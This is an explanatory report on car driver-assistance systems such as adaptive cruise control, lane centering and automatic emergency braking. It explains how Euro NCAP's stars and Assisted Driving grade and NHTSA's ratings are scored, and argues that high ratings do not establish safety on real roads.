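# Independent safety ratings for driver-assistance systems: what Euro NCAP and NHTSA measure, and why a high rating does not establish safety in use

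## Driver-assistance systems, safety ratings and what "safe in use" means

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving, or warn the driver and brake when a crash is close. Independent organisations test new cars and publish the results as stars or grades so that buyers can compare models. Since the early 2010s, their tests have included some driver-assistance systems. The two main programmes are Euro NCAP in Europe and the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

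A high rating shows that a car did well in tests. Concluding that its driver assistance is safe to use takes several more steps, some of them weakly supported. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, steers and keeps its distance on highways. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products for its members, ranked it first among such systems in 2023, but it was running during two fatal crashes in early 2024. These facts are compatible because a ranking and a crash record measure different things.

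### The functions on one motorway drive

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed set by the driver, as ordinary cruise control does, but also measures the gap to the vehicle ahead. If a driver sets 110 km/h on a motorway and closes on a van doing 95, her car slows and follows at a preset distance, then speeds up again once the van moves over. Ordinary cruise control would stay at 110 and, unless she intervened, run into the van. With ACC, the driver still does all the steering.

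A few minutes later she switches on lane centering. A camera detects the lane markings, and the car continuously makes small steering corrections to stay near the middle of the lane. ACC and lane centering used together make up partial automation. The car now handles speed, distance and steering, and her job is to watch the road and step in when needed. That job is easy to neglect, so these cars also have driver monitoring, which might use a camera aimed at the driver's eyes or a sensor that detects hands on the wheel. If she seems to have stopped paying attention, the car gives escalating alerts.

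Further on, traffic has stopped. Suppose ACC does not slow the car and she has not noticed. Forward collision warning (FCW) sounds an alert, but she has to brake herself. If she brakes too gently or not at all, automatic emergency braking (AEB) intervenes. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers, describes two types of AEB. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too weakly, and crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver has not touched the pedal.

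AEB can be useful even when it does not prevent a crash. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the insurers' research body IIHS, describes a 2013 demonstration in which a Mercedes hit the back of a stationary Chevrolet at 25 mph and then at 12 mph. The lower speed was the one to which the Mercedes's own AEB had slowed it in track tests. Damage was about $28,000 in the faster crash and $5,700 in the slower one.

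ACC and lane centering do part of the driving for as long as they are on, which may be hours. FCW and AEB are crash-avoidance functions that may do nothing for months and then act for a second or two. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind most of the vocabulary in this field, counts a system as driving automation only if it performs at least part of the driving on a sustained basis. AEB is automatic, but the standard excludes it because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role as it was.

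This matters for safety because the two kinds of function can go wrong in different ways. If AEB fails to brake, the driver is in much the same position as she would have been without it, unless she had come to rely on it. Partial automation changes what she does throughout the trip. It can prevent some errors, such as drifting out of lane, and introduce others, such as looking at a phone because the system seems to be working well. Mueller reports that front crash prevention (FCW and AEB) reduces crashes on real roads, but says of partial automation that "we don't know if it improves safety."

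The names of these systems can also confuse drivers. Lane *keeping* assistance steers the car back when it is about to leave its lane, whereas lane *centering* steers continuously. The National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025) lists confusing the two among the errors that educators should correct. NHTSA's guide gives lane keeping assistance as an example of continuous help, but further down the same page describes it as starting only when the car drifts. Carmakers add their own brand names. In Consumer Reports' *Clearing the Confusion*, six organisations, including SAE International, proposed common terms because the industry's names often seemed to put marketing ahead of clarity. Consumer Reports calls partial automation "active driving assistance", while Euro NCAP calls it "Highway Assist".

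### Level 2 and the duty to supervise

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, and the lowest three cover driver assistance. At Level 0, the car gives warnings and intervenes momentarily. At Level 1, it gives continuous help with either steering or speed, so ACC alone is Level 1. At Level 2, called partial automation, it helps with both at once. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes the driver as "fully responsible" at all three levels. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, adds that this holds even when the driver is not steering and has both feet off the pedals.

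An SAE level describes the functions that are on at a given moment, not the car itself. The driver on the motorway went from Level 0 to Level 1 to Level 2 in a few minutes, and would return to Level 0 by switching everything off. The levels also define the role a driver is supposed to play, whether or not they fulfil it. SAE International gives the example of someone who uses ACC and fails to watch the road, who still has the role of driver while neglecting it. A driver using Level 2 functions is therefore required to supervise them but may not be doing so.

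### Ratings, legal standards and defect investigations

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle safety standard as "a minimum standard" for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their cars comply, and NHTSA buys some from dealers to check. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, which is called type approval. In both systems a car either passes or fails, so the result does not show how it compares with its rivals. New standards can also take years to take effect. According to Mueller, NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 that requires AEB on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2029, and it now wants to move the date to 2031.

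Consumer safety ratings measure how cars perform beyond the legal minimum. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by the US Congress's audit office, illustrates this with NHTSA's frontal crash tests at the time. The legal test ran the car into a barrier at 30 mph, and the rating test was the same except that the speed was 35 mph. The higher speed adds 36 percent to the energy of the crash and makes differences between cars clearer. The rating had no pass mark. It was meant to tell buyers which car did better and so give manufacturers a commercial reason to improve, which the Consumer Federation of America (2019) calls "regulation by information."

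So a rating is relative, and a low one does not mean the car is dangerous. A car with zero Euro NCAP stars is legal to sell. Euro NCAP's *How To Read The Stars* says that a poorly rated car "is not necessarily unsafe", only less safe than better-rated competitors. Euro NCAP also advises buyers to compare only cars of similar size and mass.

A defect investigation starts instead with cars already on the road that seem to have something wrong with them. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists owner complaints, manufacturer reports, and police and media accounts among the possible sources, and gives no set number of complaints that opens a case. Investigators ask whether a defect presents an unreasonable risk to safety. If it does, the manufacturer may have to recall the cars and repair them free of charge. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months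 and the deeper engineering analysis within 18.

NHTSA conducts few formal investigations, in part because manufacturers often agree to a recall first. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 75,267 consumer complaints, 966 recalls and 88 formal investigations for 2019.

In the United States, NHTSA sets safety standards, rates cars and investigates defects, so the three jobs are easy to confuse. A car can meet every standard, earn five stars and still turn out to have a defect, because NHTSA assesses something different each time, using different evidence.

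### Who publishes ratings

The US programme came first. Congress asked for comparative safety information in a 1972 act, and GAO dates NHTSA's first tests, of 1979 model-year cars, to 1978. The tests covered only frontal crashes, and NHTSA published the raw injury scores. It introduced star ratings with the 1994 model year, after Congress had asked for something that buyers could understand more easily.

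Euro NCAP released its first results on 4 February 1997, for seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) reports that the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo did best, with three stars out of four, and that the Rover 100, a big seller, got one. Manufacturers protested that four stars were impossible, but Volvo's S40 earned four about five months later.

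Both programmes thus began with crash tests and added driver assistance later. Since 2018 Euro NCAP has also evaluated highway assistance, its term for adaptive cruise control combined with lane centering. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* calls this "a comfort system". Euro NCAP grades it as Entry, Moderate, Good or Very Good and publishes the grade separately from the stars. NHTSA's stars cover crash protection and rollover. For driver assistance, the agency recommends certain functions and identifies the cars whose systems pass its tests.

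Two other US organizations publish influential ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, rates crash protection and front crash prevention. Since 2024 it has also rated the safeguards that keep drivers attentive under partial automation. Consumer Reports tests and ranks driver-assistance systems as part of its car reviews.

### Safety in use

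Safety in use means how often and how badly people inside or outside the car are hurt when ordinary drivers use a system on real roads, compared with the same driving without it. To measure it, researchers need a count of harm and the exposure, which is the amount of driving over which the harm occurred. GAO reports 42,643 deaths in the United States in 2003, at a rate of 1.48 per 100 million miles. That implies about 2.9 trillion miles of driving, or one death for every 68 million miles.

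For an assistance system the quantity of interest is a ratio:

(harm with the system ÷ miles with the system) ÷ (harm without it ÷ miles without it)

A result below 1 means less harm per mile with the system on. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to find a comparison that covers "the same driving". Partial automation is used mostly on fast roads, where Mueller notes that crashes are relatively infrequent, so it would appear safer than the average for all roads even if it had no effect. The driver matters at least as much as the road. Kahane (1994), in a study for NHTSA, observed that raw death rates by model mainly reflect the kind of people who drive each car. Fast cars popular with young men have exceptionally many fatal crashes, yet they may protect their occupants as well as any other model.

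Harm per mile is the sum, over every kind of dangerous situation, of how often the situation arises per mile, times the chance that it ends in a crash, times the harm such a crash does. A track test of AEB measures the chance of a crash and the speed of impact in a handful of situations, with the driver's behaviour fixed in advance. It does not measure how often those situations arise. Partial automation may change that frequency, because a driver who has stopped watching meets more of them unprepared.

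Crash tests mostly avoided this difficulty because, as Kahane points out, how carefully each driver was driving beforehand hardly affects who survives once two cars are about to collide head-on. A dummy can therefore represent the driver in a crash test, but not someone who has to supervise a driver-assistance system for two hours.

### From "highly rated" to "safe in use"

Anyone who infers from a high rating that a system is safe in use relies on five premises, usually without stating them. The following sections test them in this order.

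1. The rating covers the function in question. Five US stars concern crash protection and rollover, so they carry no information about lane centering.
2. The tests resemble the crashes that kill. Euro NCAP describes its tests as simplified versions of important real accidents and accepts that no rating can fully capture the real world.
3. Drivers behave as the rating supposes. For partial automation, that means they keep supervising.
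4. The car on the road is the car that was tested. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that the programme picks the best-selling version in Europe and typically tests it with the safety equipment that is standard across the EU. A given owner may have a different version, or different software.
5. Better scores go with fewer crashes, or with less harm when crashes happen.

Researchers can check the fifth premise, unlike the others, directly against crash records. If cars with better-rated systems reliably hurt fewer people per mile, it would matter much less whether the test scenarios looked realistic. Kahane did a similar check for crash protection, using 396 head-on collisions between cars that had NCAP results, all with belted drivers, and adjusting for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex. Drivers of the cars with good scores had on average a 20 to 25 percent lower risk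 of death than drivers of the cars with poor scores. He warned that the result does not guarantee anything about how two particular models compare.

That is good evidence that a frontal crash rating measures something real. But the evidence is about what happens to a belted driver in a collision in cars from 1979 to 1991. It does not automatically apply to a system whose effect depends on what the driver does in the minutes before a collision.

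## How Euro NCAP scores cars and grades highway assistance

Euro NCAP can publish two easily confused results for the same car. The star rating covers the whole car, including crash protection and automatic emergency braking. The Assisted Driving grade covers only partial automation. A five-star car can have a mediocre Assisted Driving grade or none at all.

Euro NCAP grades highway assistance separately from its star rating mainly because carmakers typically sell partial automation as an option. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), equipment normally counts towards the stars only if it is standard throughout the region that the programme covers, or if enough of the cars sold have it. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives partial automation's optional status as the reason for keeping the grade apart from the stars "for the time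 being". For the grade, the laboratory tests a car with every relevant assistance option, including any that owners pay for by subscription.

Optional equipment can also change a car's star rating. In September 2026, Euro NCAP (2026) gave the Cupra Raval four stars with standard equipment and five with an optional Safety Pack. A buyer who has seen "five stars" in an advertisement needs to know whether the car on sale has the pack.

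### The star rating from 2026

Euro NCAP (2025) described the 2026 scheme as its largest revision since it introduced the overall rating in 2009, and plans to update the tests every three years. The scheme has four stages, from ordinary driving to rescue after a crash, each worth 100 points.

| Stage | Where the 100 points come from |
|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Occupant monitoring 30, driver engagement 30, vehicle assistance 40 |
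| Crash Avoidance | Frontal collisions 60, lane-departure collisions 20, low-speed collisions 20 |
| Crash Protection | Frontal impact 40, side impact 35, rear impact 5, impacts with pedestrians and cyclists 20 |
| Post-Crash Safety | Rescue information 40, post-crash intervention 25, getting people out 35 |

To earn five stars, a car must score at least 80 percent in every stage. The threshold drops by 10 percentage points for each star below that, to 40 percent for one star. The weakest stage therefore usually decides the result, though a car may transfer up to five surplus points to a neighbouring stage. Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, in which Crash Protection counts for half, but uses it only to pick the best cars of the year. Some extra conditions apply. For example, a car that meets every five-star threshold still gets four stars if part of a dummy, such as the head or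 chest, is rated red in a crash test.

Carmakers have two years to adapt before the full thresholds take effect in 2028. Five stars require 60 percent in Safe Driving and 70 percent in Crash Avoidance in 2026, and 70 and 80 percent in 2027. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that the BMW iX3, one of the first cars rated under the scheme, earned five stars in July with 73 percent in Safe Driving, 83 in Crash Avoidance, 86 in Crash Protection and 95 in Post-Crash Safety. Under the 2028 thresholds, the same scores would earn four stars. Moving the car's three spare points from Crash Avoidance would raise Safe Driving only to 76 percent, short of the required 80. The Zeekr 7GT, which also earned five stars, scored 79 percent in Safe Driving and 89 in Crash Avoidance, so it would keep its fifth star by moving one point. A 2026 rating is therefore not directly comparable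 with a later one.

Assistance functions count in two of the stages. Crash Avoidance mostly covers AEB, FCW and the functions that stop a car from drifting out of its lane. Safe Driving gives 25 points for driver monitoring and 20 for speed assistance, which shows drivers the speed limit and helps them keep to it. It also gives 15 points for ACC and 5 for steering assistance, which Euro NCAP assesses only together with ACC.

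So ACC and lane centering, the two halves of partial automation, supply 20 of the 400 points in the star rating. A car with neither would lose those 20 points and three more, because Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) gives eight points to an ACC that adopts the speed limit and five to a speed limiter that does the same. It could still score 77 points in Safe Driving, where five stars require 60 in 2026. Five stars are therefore weak evidence that a car has any highway assistance, or that the assistance it has is good.

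### How a poor option can cost a car its stars

The grade affects the star rating in one way. If a carmaker offers partial automation on a model, even as an option, the system must score at least half the points in each of two parts of the grade: Driver Monitoring, and Driving Collaboration, which tests how the steering assistance behaves when the driver also steers. Otherwise, the car gets none of the 25 points for driver monitoring in its star rating. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives the purpose as "to prevent overreliance".

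Losing those 25 points caps Safe Driving at 75. A car could live with that in 2026, when five stars take 60. From 2028 it would need every remaining point in the stage, plus five borrowed from Crash Avoidance, to scrape to 80, which in practice means losing the fifth star. (The overall protocol is slightly harsher in its wording than the two detailed ones. It withholds the "Driver Engagement points", a group of 30 that includes five for the layout of the car's controls. On that reading, the cap is 70 and the fifth star is out of reach from 2028.)

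The condition applies whether or not a buyer orders the system, so a car without lane centering can have a lower star rating because the optional lane centering is badly designed. This gives the manufacturer a commercial reason to fix the option, since stars are much better known than grades, though it seems odd if the stars are supposed to describe one car.

### How the grade adds up

The assessment has had the same two parts, Assistance Competence and Safety Backup, since 2020, according to Euro NCAP (2024). Under the July 2026 protocol, the laboratory produces three scores, each out of 100. Vehicle Assistance covers how much of the driving the system does and how well. Driver Engagement covers whether the driver understands the system, stays attentive and can steer alongside it. Safety Backup covers what happens when a sensor stops working, the driver passes out or a collision is close.

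| Score | Part | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle Assistance | Speed assistance | 25 |
| | ACC performance | 45 |
| | Steering assistance | 30 |
| Driver Engagement | Consumer information | 25 |
| | System status | 25 |
| | Driver monitoring | 25 |
| | Driving collaboration | 25 |
| Safety Backup | System failure | 25 |
| | Sleeping or unresponsive driver | 25 |
| | Collision avoidance | 50 |

Euro NCAP does not simply add the three together. It first combines Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement into one score, called Assistance Competence, by taking whichever is lower. This is the balance principle:

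Assistance Competence = the lower of Vehicle Assistance and Driver Engagement

Total = Assistance Competence + Safety Backup

The total is out of 200. A system needs 160 points for Very Good, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry.

Under the balance principle, the more a system does, the more it has to keep the driver involved. A system that scores 90 for assistance and 65 for engagement gets a competence score of 65, so the other 25 points of assistance don't count. An average would give it 77.5 and let a carmaker make up for weak driver engagement with better steering assistance.

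### Vehicle Assistance

Adaptive cruise control is the largest part of Vehicle Assistance, and Euro NCAP does most of the testing on a track against dummy vehicles and people. The same tests also count toward the star rating, where they are worth 15 points, which are scaled up to 45 for the highway assistance grade.

| What is ahead | Speed of the tested car (km/h) | Speed of the other road user (km/h) | Points in the grade |
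|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, straight road | 60–130 | 0 | 3 |
| Stationary car, curve | 60–130 | 0 | 3 |
| Slower car | 60–130 | 20 | 3, shared with the next row |
| Slower car | 70–130 | 60 | |
| Braking car | 55 | 50, then braking at 4 m/s² | 3 |
| Car cutting in | 50 or 120 | 10 or 70 | 3 |
| Stationary car behind a vehicle that cuts out | 70 or 90 | 0 (vehicle cutting out: 50 or 70) | 3 |
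| Stationary motorcycle, straight road and curve | 60–90 | 0 | 6 |
| Slower or braking motorcycle | as for cars | as for cars | 6 |
| Motorcycle cutting in, or revealed by a cut-out | as for cars | as for cars | 3 |
| Pedestrian walking in the same direction | 60–90 | 5 | 3 |
| Cyclist riding in the same direction | 60–90 | 20 | 3 |

Where the table gives a speed range, the speeds increase in steps of 10 km/h. For a vehicle or motorcycle ahead, each run scores one point if ACC avoids the collision, half a point if it cuts the impact speed by more than 15 km/h before AEB activates, and zero otherwise. For a pedestrian or cyclist, a reduction of more than 30 km/h is enough for the full point. Euro NCAP then scales the results to the points in the table.

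The tests are meant to isolate ACC from AEB, so only braking of up to about 5 m/s² counts, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. At that rate, a car takes about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 130 metres from 130 km/h. The fast runs at a stationary car are therefore demanding, because the sensors have to detect it and the software has to identify it as an obstacle from at least that far away.

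In the cut-in tests, another vehicle moves over from the next lane. Euro NCAP sets the timing by the time to collision when that vehicle finishes its lane change. In the fast version, the tested car is travelling at 120 km/h and the other car at 70 km/h, and the time to collision is 1.5 seconds, a gap of about 21 metres. Slowing to the other car's speed at 5 m/s² uses up about 19 metres of that gap, so an ACC that waits until the other car has settled in the lane has almost no margin. In the slow version, the tested car is travelling at 50 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, and the time to collision is zero, so the ACC has to start braking while the other car is still moving across.

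In the cut-out tests, the tested car follows a large vehicle that hides a stationary car further up the lane. Three seconds before it would hit the stationary car, which is 58 metres away at 70 km/h, the large vehicle swerves into the next lane without indicating. Because the lane then appears clear, ACC would normally speed up to the set speed of 90 km/h, which is the wrong response with a stationary car ahead.

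Because motorcycles are harder to detect than cars, the stationary motorcycle stands off-centre in the lane, with a car parked either beside it in the next lane or one metre in front of it. The laboratory picks the car's position at random, and either position could mask the motorcycle. The pedestrian and the cyclist are in line with the edge of the test car, so it could hit them if it brakes slightly too late.

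The laboratory drives only some of the test runs. The carmaker predicts the result at each speed, and for stationary and slower vehicles the laboratory usually checks the highest speed at which the carmaker predicts the car will avoid the collision, the highest at which it predicts a partial reduction, and one speed chosen at random. If a result misses the prediction, the laboratory tests neighbouring speeds until the predictions hold. It drives all the cut-in and cut-out tests, and it runs the full set for carmakers that send no predictions. Checking only some runs keeps the cost down, and the random speed makes it risky to exaggerate, but part of a published score rests on the carmaker's own figures.

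ACC can earn six more points. Three are for slowing down for curves, roundabouts, junctions without right of way, traffic lights and stop signs, at 0.6 points each. The other three are for restarting after stopping in a queue. To earn all three, the car must pull away by itself when the queue moves, but stay stopped if a pedestrian dummy is in front of it or the driver is looking elsewhere. A system that waits for the driver to confirm gets half.

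For steering, the car goes through an S-bend at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h with the other lane functions off. The first turn has a radius of 787 metres and the second 374 metres. At each speed, the car gets full marks if it stays within its lane through both turns, and half if it crosses the line in the second turn but heads back towards its lane. At 130 km/h, the second turn produces a sideways acceleration of about 3.5 m/s², or over a third of gravity. The steering test is worth 24 points, and a system gets another six if it can change lanes once the driver has asked or agreed.

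The remaining 25 points are for speed assistance, which Euro NCAP does test on public roads. Its testers drive at least 2,000 km through three to five countries and compare the speed limit on the car's display with the real one. Euro NCAP found that the iX3 got 86 percent of the changes in the limit right and the 7GT 79 percent. Accuracy matters for partial automation because many systems now offer to set the ACC to the limit they detect.

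### Driver Engagement

Driver Engagement has four parts, each worth 25 points. Euro NCAP scores the first, consumer information, without driving the car. A system gets ten points if its name includes some form of the word "assist", five if the name is neutral, and none if it includes "auto", "pilot" or anything else that suggests more automation than the car has. Advertising is worth another five points, and a single misleading item, such as a photograph of a driver with her hands off the wheel, loses all five. A short guide and a clear handbook are worth five each. Euro NCAP reasons that what people read before they first use a system may affect how much help they expect from it.

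This part is easy for a carmaker to improve. If engagement is the lower of the two scores, changing a name from "pilot" to "assist" adds as many as ten points to the total, half the distance between one grade and the next, without changing how the car drives. The reasoning about expectations may be sound, but the carmaker gets those points whether or not any driver behaves differently.

System status covers what the driver can see and hear while driving. A display in the driver's line of sight should always show whether the car is providing no assistance, ACC alone or ACC with lane centering, and whether it has detected a vehicle ahead. If the assistance drops out, for instance when rain blocks a sensor, the car should also alert the driver with a sound or vibration. Otherwise the driver may think the car is still steering, which is more dangerous than never having switched the steering assistance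 on.

Driver monitoring has five points for detecting hands on the wheel and 20 for responding to distraction, including phone use. A system can earn four of the 20 by locking the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three lapses within 30 minutes.

Five of the points for driving collaboration depend on how much force it takes to steer with lane centering on. In the "pothole" test, the car travels at 72 km/h and a smooth steering input moves it sideways within the lane, as if to avoid a hole. The testers measure the force needed at the steering wheel, then repeat the manoeuvre with lane centering off. They also try a partial lane change. A system gets all five points if it needs no more than 2.5 newton metres, or no more than a third above the force with lane centering off. It gets none if it at least doubles the force.

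The other 20 points are for how the system responds. It should keep assisting throughout the pothole manoeuvre. It may stop assisting during a partial lane change if it resumes afterwards, and it should stop assisting for a full one. Lane centering that resists the driver's steering or switches off whenever she touches the wheel discourages her from steering. Euro NCAP awards these 20 points all or nothing, so a system that misses them gets at most five of the 25 points for collaboration. That is less than the 50 percent required for the car to keep its driver-monitoring points in the star rating, so this test may affect the stars more than any other in the grade.

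### Safety Backup

The system-failure tests check whether a car detects that it can no longer sense properly. The laboratory covers each sensor in turn with a material that blocks its signal, and also half-covers cameras. It does this before the car starts, while the car is moving with the assistance off, and while the assistance is on. The car earns most of the points if the system does not switch on or, when already on, cancels within two minutes. A visible warning within five minutes earns the rest. The two-minute limit is generous, because a car travelling at 130 km/h would cover more than four kilometres in that time, compared with one kilometre at the test's maximum speed of 30 km/h.

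A carmaker can also declare that the system works just as well without the sensor, perhaps because other sensors overlap with it. The laboratory then repeats a braking or steering test with the sensor covered. If the car passes, it gets 20 of the 25 points for that sensor, and five more for a message telling the driver that the sensor is blocked.

Another 25 points concern drivers who fall asleep or stop responding. When the car detects that the driver is nodding off or asleep, it should warn the driver and take a precaution, such as leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. These responses are worth five points each. The response to an unresponsive driver is worth 15. In one version of the test, the driver travels at 80 km/h in the second lane of a straight track, then lets go of the wheel and does nothing more. The car earns ten points if it keeps steering and brings itself to a controlled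 stop or a crawl. It earns up to five more for moving out of the way, with full marks for reaching the emergency lane.

Collision avoidance makes up the other half of Safety Backup. Its scenarios are largely those of the ACC tests, but AEB may now help. A car earns one point for each run in which it avoids the collision. If the target is a car or motorcycle, cutting the impact speed by more than 30 km/h earns half a point. If the collision happens, a warning more than 1.5 seconds beforehand adds a quarter point. Some scenarios are harsher than before. In the cut-out test, the vehicle ahead now moves aside two seconds before the obstacle instead of three. In the slow cut-in, the time to collision is minus 1.5 seconds, so a car that did not react would hit the other vehicle well before it finished changing lanes.

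These runs with cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists are worth 25 of the 50 points for collision avoidance. Lane support is worth the other 25. The laboratory repeats the S-bend at any speed at which the car left its lane, this time with the emergency lane functions on (20 points). It also checks whether the car prevents the driver from moving into the path of an overtaking vehicle (5 points).

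### Working out a grade

The three systems below are invented.

| System | Vehicle Assistance | Driver Engagement | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 65 | 65 | 85 | 150 | Good |
| B | 80 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 160 | Very Good |
| C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 160 | Very Good |

System A scores higher than System B on both assistance and backup but gets a lower grade because it does too little to keep its driver engaged. Even perfect steering and ACC would leave its total at 150. Ten more points for driver engagement would raise its grade to Very Good.

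System C keeps its score of 160 because Euro NCAP sets no minimum for either part of the grade, so high competence can offset a weak backup. The only minimum scores in the grading protocol are the two 50 percent conditions, which affect only the stars.

The tests overlap, which limits how low System C's backup score could be. To score 100 for Vehicle Assistance, its ACC must have avoided every stationary, slower and braking vehicle without help from AEB, and its steering must have held the lane through every S-bend. Those results alone earn roughly 36 of the 50 points for collision avoidance. To finish with a backup score of only 60, System C would have to lose more than half of the 50 points for blocked sensors and incapacitated drivers. It would then drive very well and keep its driver alert, but cope badly if she passed out or its sensors failed. The "Very Good" grade would not show that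 weakness, which is a reason to look at the separate scores.

A Very Good grade does not by itself prove that a car monitors the driver well. A system that scores zero for driver monitoring can still reach 75 for Driver Engagement, and so 75 for competence. If it cannot tell when the driver is asleep, it loses ten points of Safety Backup but can still reach 90, because the 80 km/h test accepts a car that infers an unresponsive driver from the lack of steering. The total would be 165, which is Very Good. No carmaker is likely to aim for this result, because the system would need nearly full marks everywhere else and the car would lose its 25 driver-monitoring points in the star rating.

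A high grade also does not prove that the system brakes for stationary vehicles. A system that never responds to a stationary car, on a straight road or a curve, at any speed, loses six points of Vehicle Assistance and four of Safety Backup. If it also fails all the car cut-out tests, it loses about four more. That is about 14 points out of 200, so a system that would otherwise have scored 175 is still graded Very Good. If its engagement score was already well below its assistance score, the lost assistance points do not affect its total, which falls by only five points. This is an extreme case, since a car that did not respond to stationary cars would probably do badly in other tests as well. But because the grade adds up dozens of results, a system can have a serious weakness in one type of situation and still get a high grade.

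In June 2025, under the previous version of the protocol, the Kia EV3 scored 74 percent for Assistance Competence and 88 percent for Safety Backup, a total of 162, and was graded Very Good, according to Euro NCAP's *Kia EV3 Highway Driving Assist 2* (2025). Euro NCAP gave the same grade to the Porsche Macan, the Renault 5 and the Toyota bZ4X, according to its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). So a car can get the top grade while missing about a quarter of the competence points.

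### What the grade rewards and what it leaves out

The balance principle is the scheme's best feature. Euro NCAP gives no credit for assistance beyond the level of driver engagement, which removes the incentive to build systems that people stop supervising. A simpler test could create that incentive, because it would reward the system that steers most smoothly and needs the driver least. The 50 percent conditions give even a carmaker that cares only about stars a reason to take the principle seriously.

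The formula could be stricter. A system that scores 90 for assistance and 65 for engagement gets the same competence score as one that scores 65 for both. If more capable assistance needs a more engaged driver, the first system should be riskier, but the formula treats them as equal.

Euro NCAP's stars and grade come from track tests, laboratory tests, documents and some supervised road driving, not from counts of crashes on the road. A system with years of crash records takes the same tests as one launched last month. The road driving is far too short to make up for the missing crash data. At the 2003 US rate of one death per 68 million miles, testers would have to repeat a 2,000 km drive about 55,000 times before they could expect a single death.

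## What NHTSA tests and what it leaves unrated

NHTSA has no counterpart to Euro NCAP's Assisted Driving grade. It gives a pass or fail to each of a short list of assistance functions, and the results do not affect a car's star rating. It does not rate ACC, lane centering or the two working together, nor does it rate how well a car keeps the driver watching the road.

### Stars for crashes, checkmarks for assistance

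NHTSA gives cars star ratings based on a frontal crash test, two kinds of side-impact test and a rollover assessment, and has combined these into one overall rating since the 2011 model year. For driver assistance, its website shows a checkmark for each recommended function that passes NHTSA's test. The checkmarks don't affect the star rating, so a five-star car may have none.

Until recently the list had four functions: FCW, lane departure warning and the two forms of AEB, crash imminent braking and dynamic brake support. With NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), published that December, the agency made the AEB tests harder and added four more functions:

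- pedestrian AEB, which brakes for people on foot
- lane keeping assist, which steers a drifting car back into its lane
- blind spot warning, which alerts the driver to a vehicle alongside
- blind spot intervention, which acts to stop the car from moving over into that vehicle.

Pedestrian safety was an obvious gap in NHTSA's ratings. NHTSA reports that between 2001 and 2021, deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose 51 percent, from 4,901 to 7,388.

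NHTSA also drops functions from its list. It stopped recommending electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, in the 2014 model year because a federal standard had made it compulsory. It does not retire its star ratings this way. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the five-star rating "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five stars.

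### How a car passes

| Function | Situation | Speed of the tested car (km/h) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, driver does not brake | Stopped car | 40–80 | 5 |
| | Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 | 5 |
| | Car ahead brakes | 50 or 80 | 8 |
| | Harmless steel plate on the road | 80 | 1 |
| AEB, driver brakes | Stopped car | 70–100 | 4 |
| | Car moving at 20 km/h | 70–100 | 4 |
| | Car ahead brakes | 50 or 80 | 8 |
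| | Harmless steel plate on the road | 80 | 1 |
| Pedestrian AEB, daylight | Six situations | 10–60 | 36 |
| Pedestrian AEB, darkness | The same six | 10–60, or 10–40 for a child | 34 |
| Lane keeping assist and lane departure warning | Drift towards a lane line | 72 | 50 |
| Blind spot warning | Vehicle passing or changing lanes nearby | 72 | 20 |
| Blind spot intervention | Lane change towards another vehicle | 72 | 12 |

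In the stopped-vehicle test, the car approaches a dummy car at 40 km/h. If it stops without touching the dummy, it repeats the test at 50, and so on up to 80. A second series, from 70 to 100 km/h, adds a robot that presses the brake pedal one second after the car's warning. The warning must be visible and audible and must come before automatic braking starts. With the same braking force, stopping from 100 km/h takes more than six times the distance needed from 40, so the last runs are by far the hardest.

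In the toughest test with a braking car ahead, both cars travel at 80 km/h with 12 metres between them, a gap of about half a second. The front car then brakes at half the acceleration of gravity. In the steel plate test, a car fails if it brakes sharply for the plate, because needless hard braking can itself cause a crash.

The pedestrian AEB tests use dummies to represent people in the car's path, including an adult standing still, an adult walking away from the car, an adult running across from the left and a child running out from behind an obstruction. The car must avoid any contact at each test speed. The laboratory repeats the tests in the dark with low-beam headlights and no street lighting, and gives a separate mark for each condition. The top test speed is 60 km/h (37 mph), so the mark does not measure how the system responds to a person on a highway.

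In the lane keeping test, a car travels at 72 km/h (45 mph) and drifts sideways at 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second. It must show a warning and steer back before it is more than 0.3 metres over the line. At the fastest drift, the car would reach that limit about 1.75 seconds after the point where a warning is first allowed. Some runs have a line on each side of the lane, to check whether the system corrects so hard that the car leaves the other side. The lane is always straight, so a pass shows that the car can recover from a drift, but not that it can do the much harder task of following a motorway's curves for an hour.

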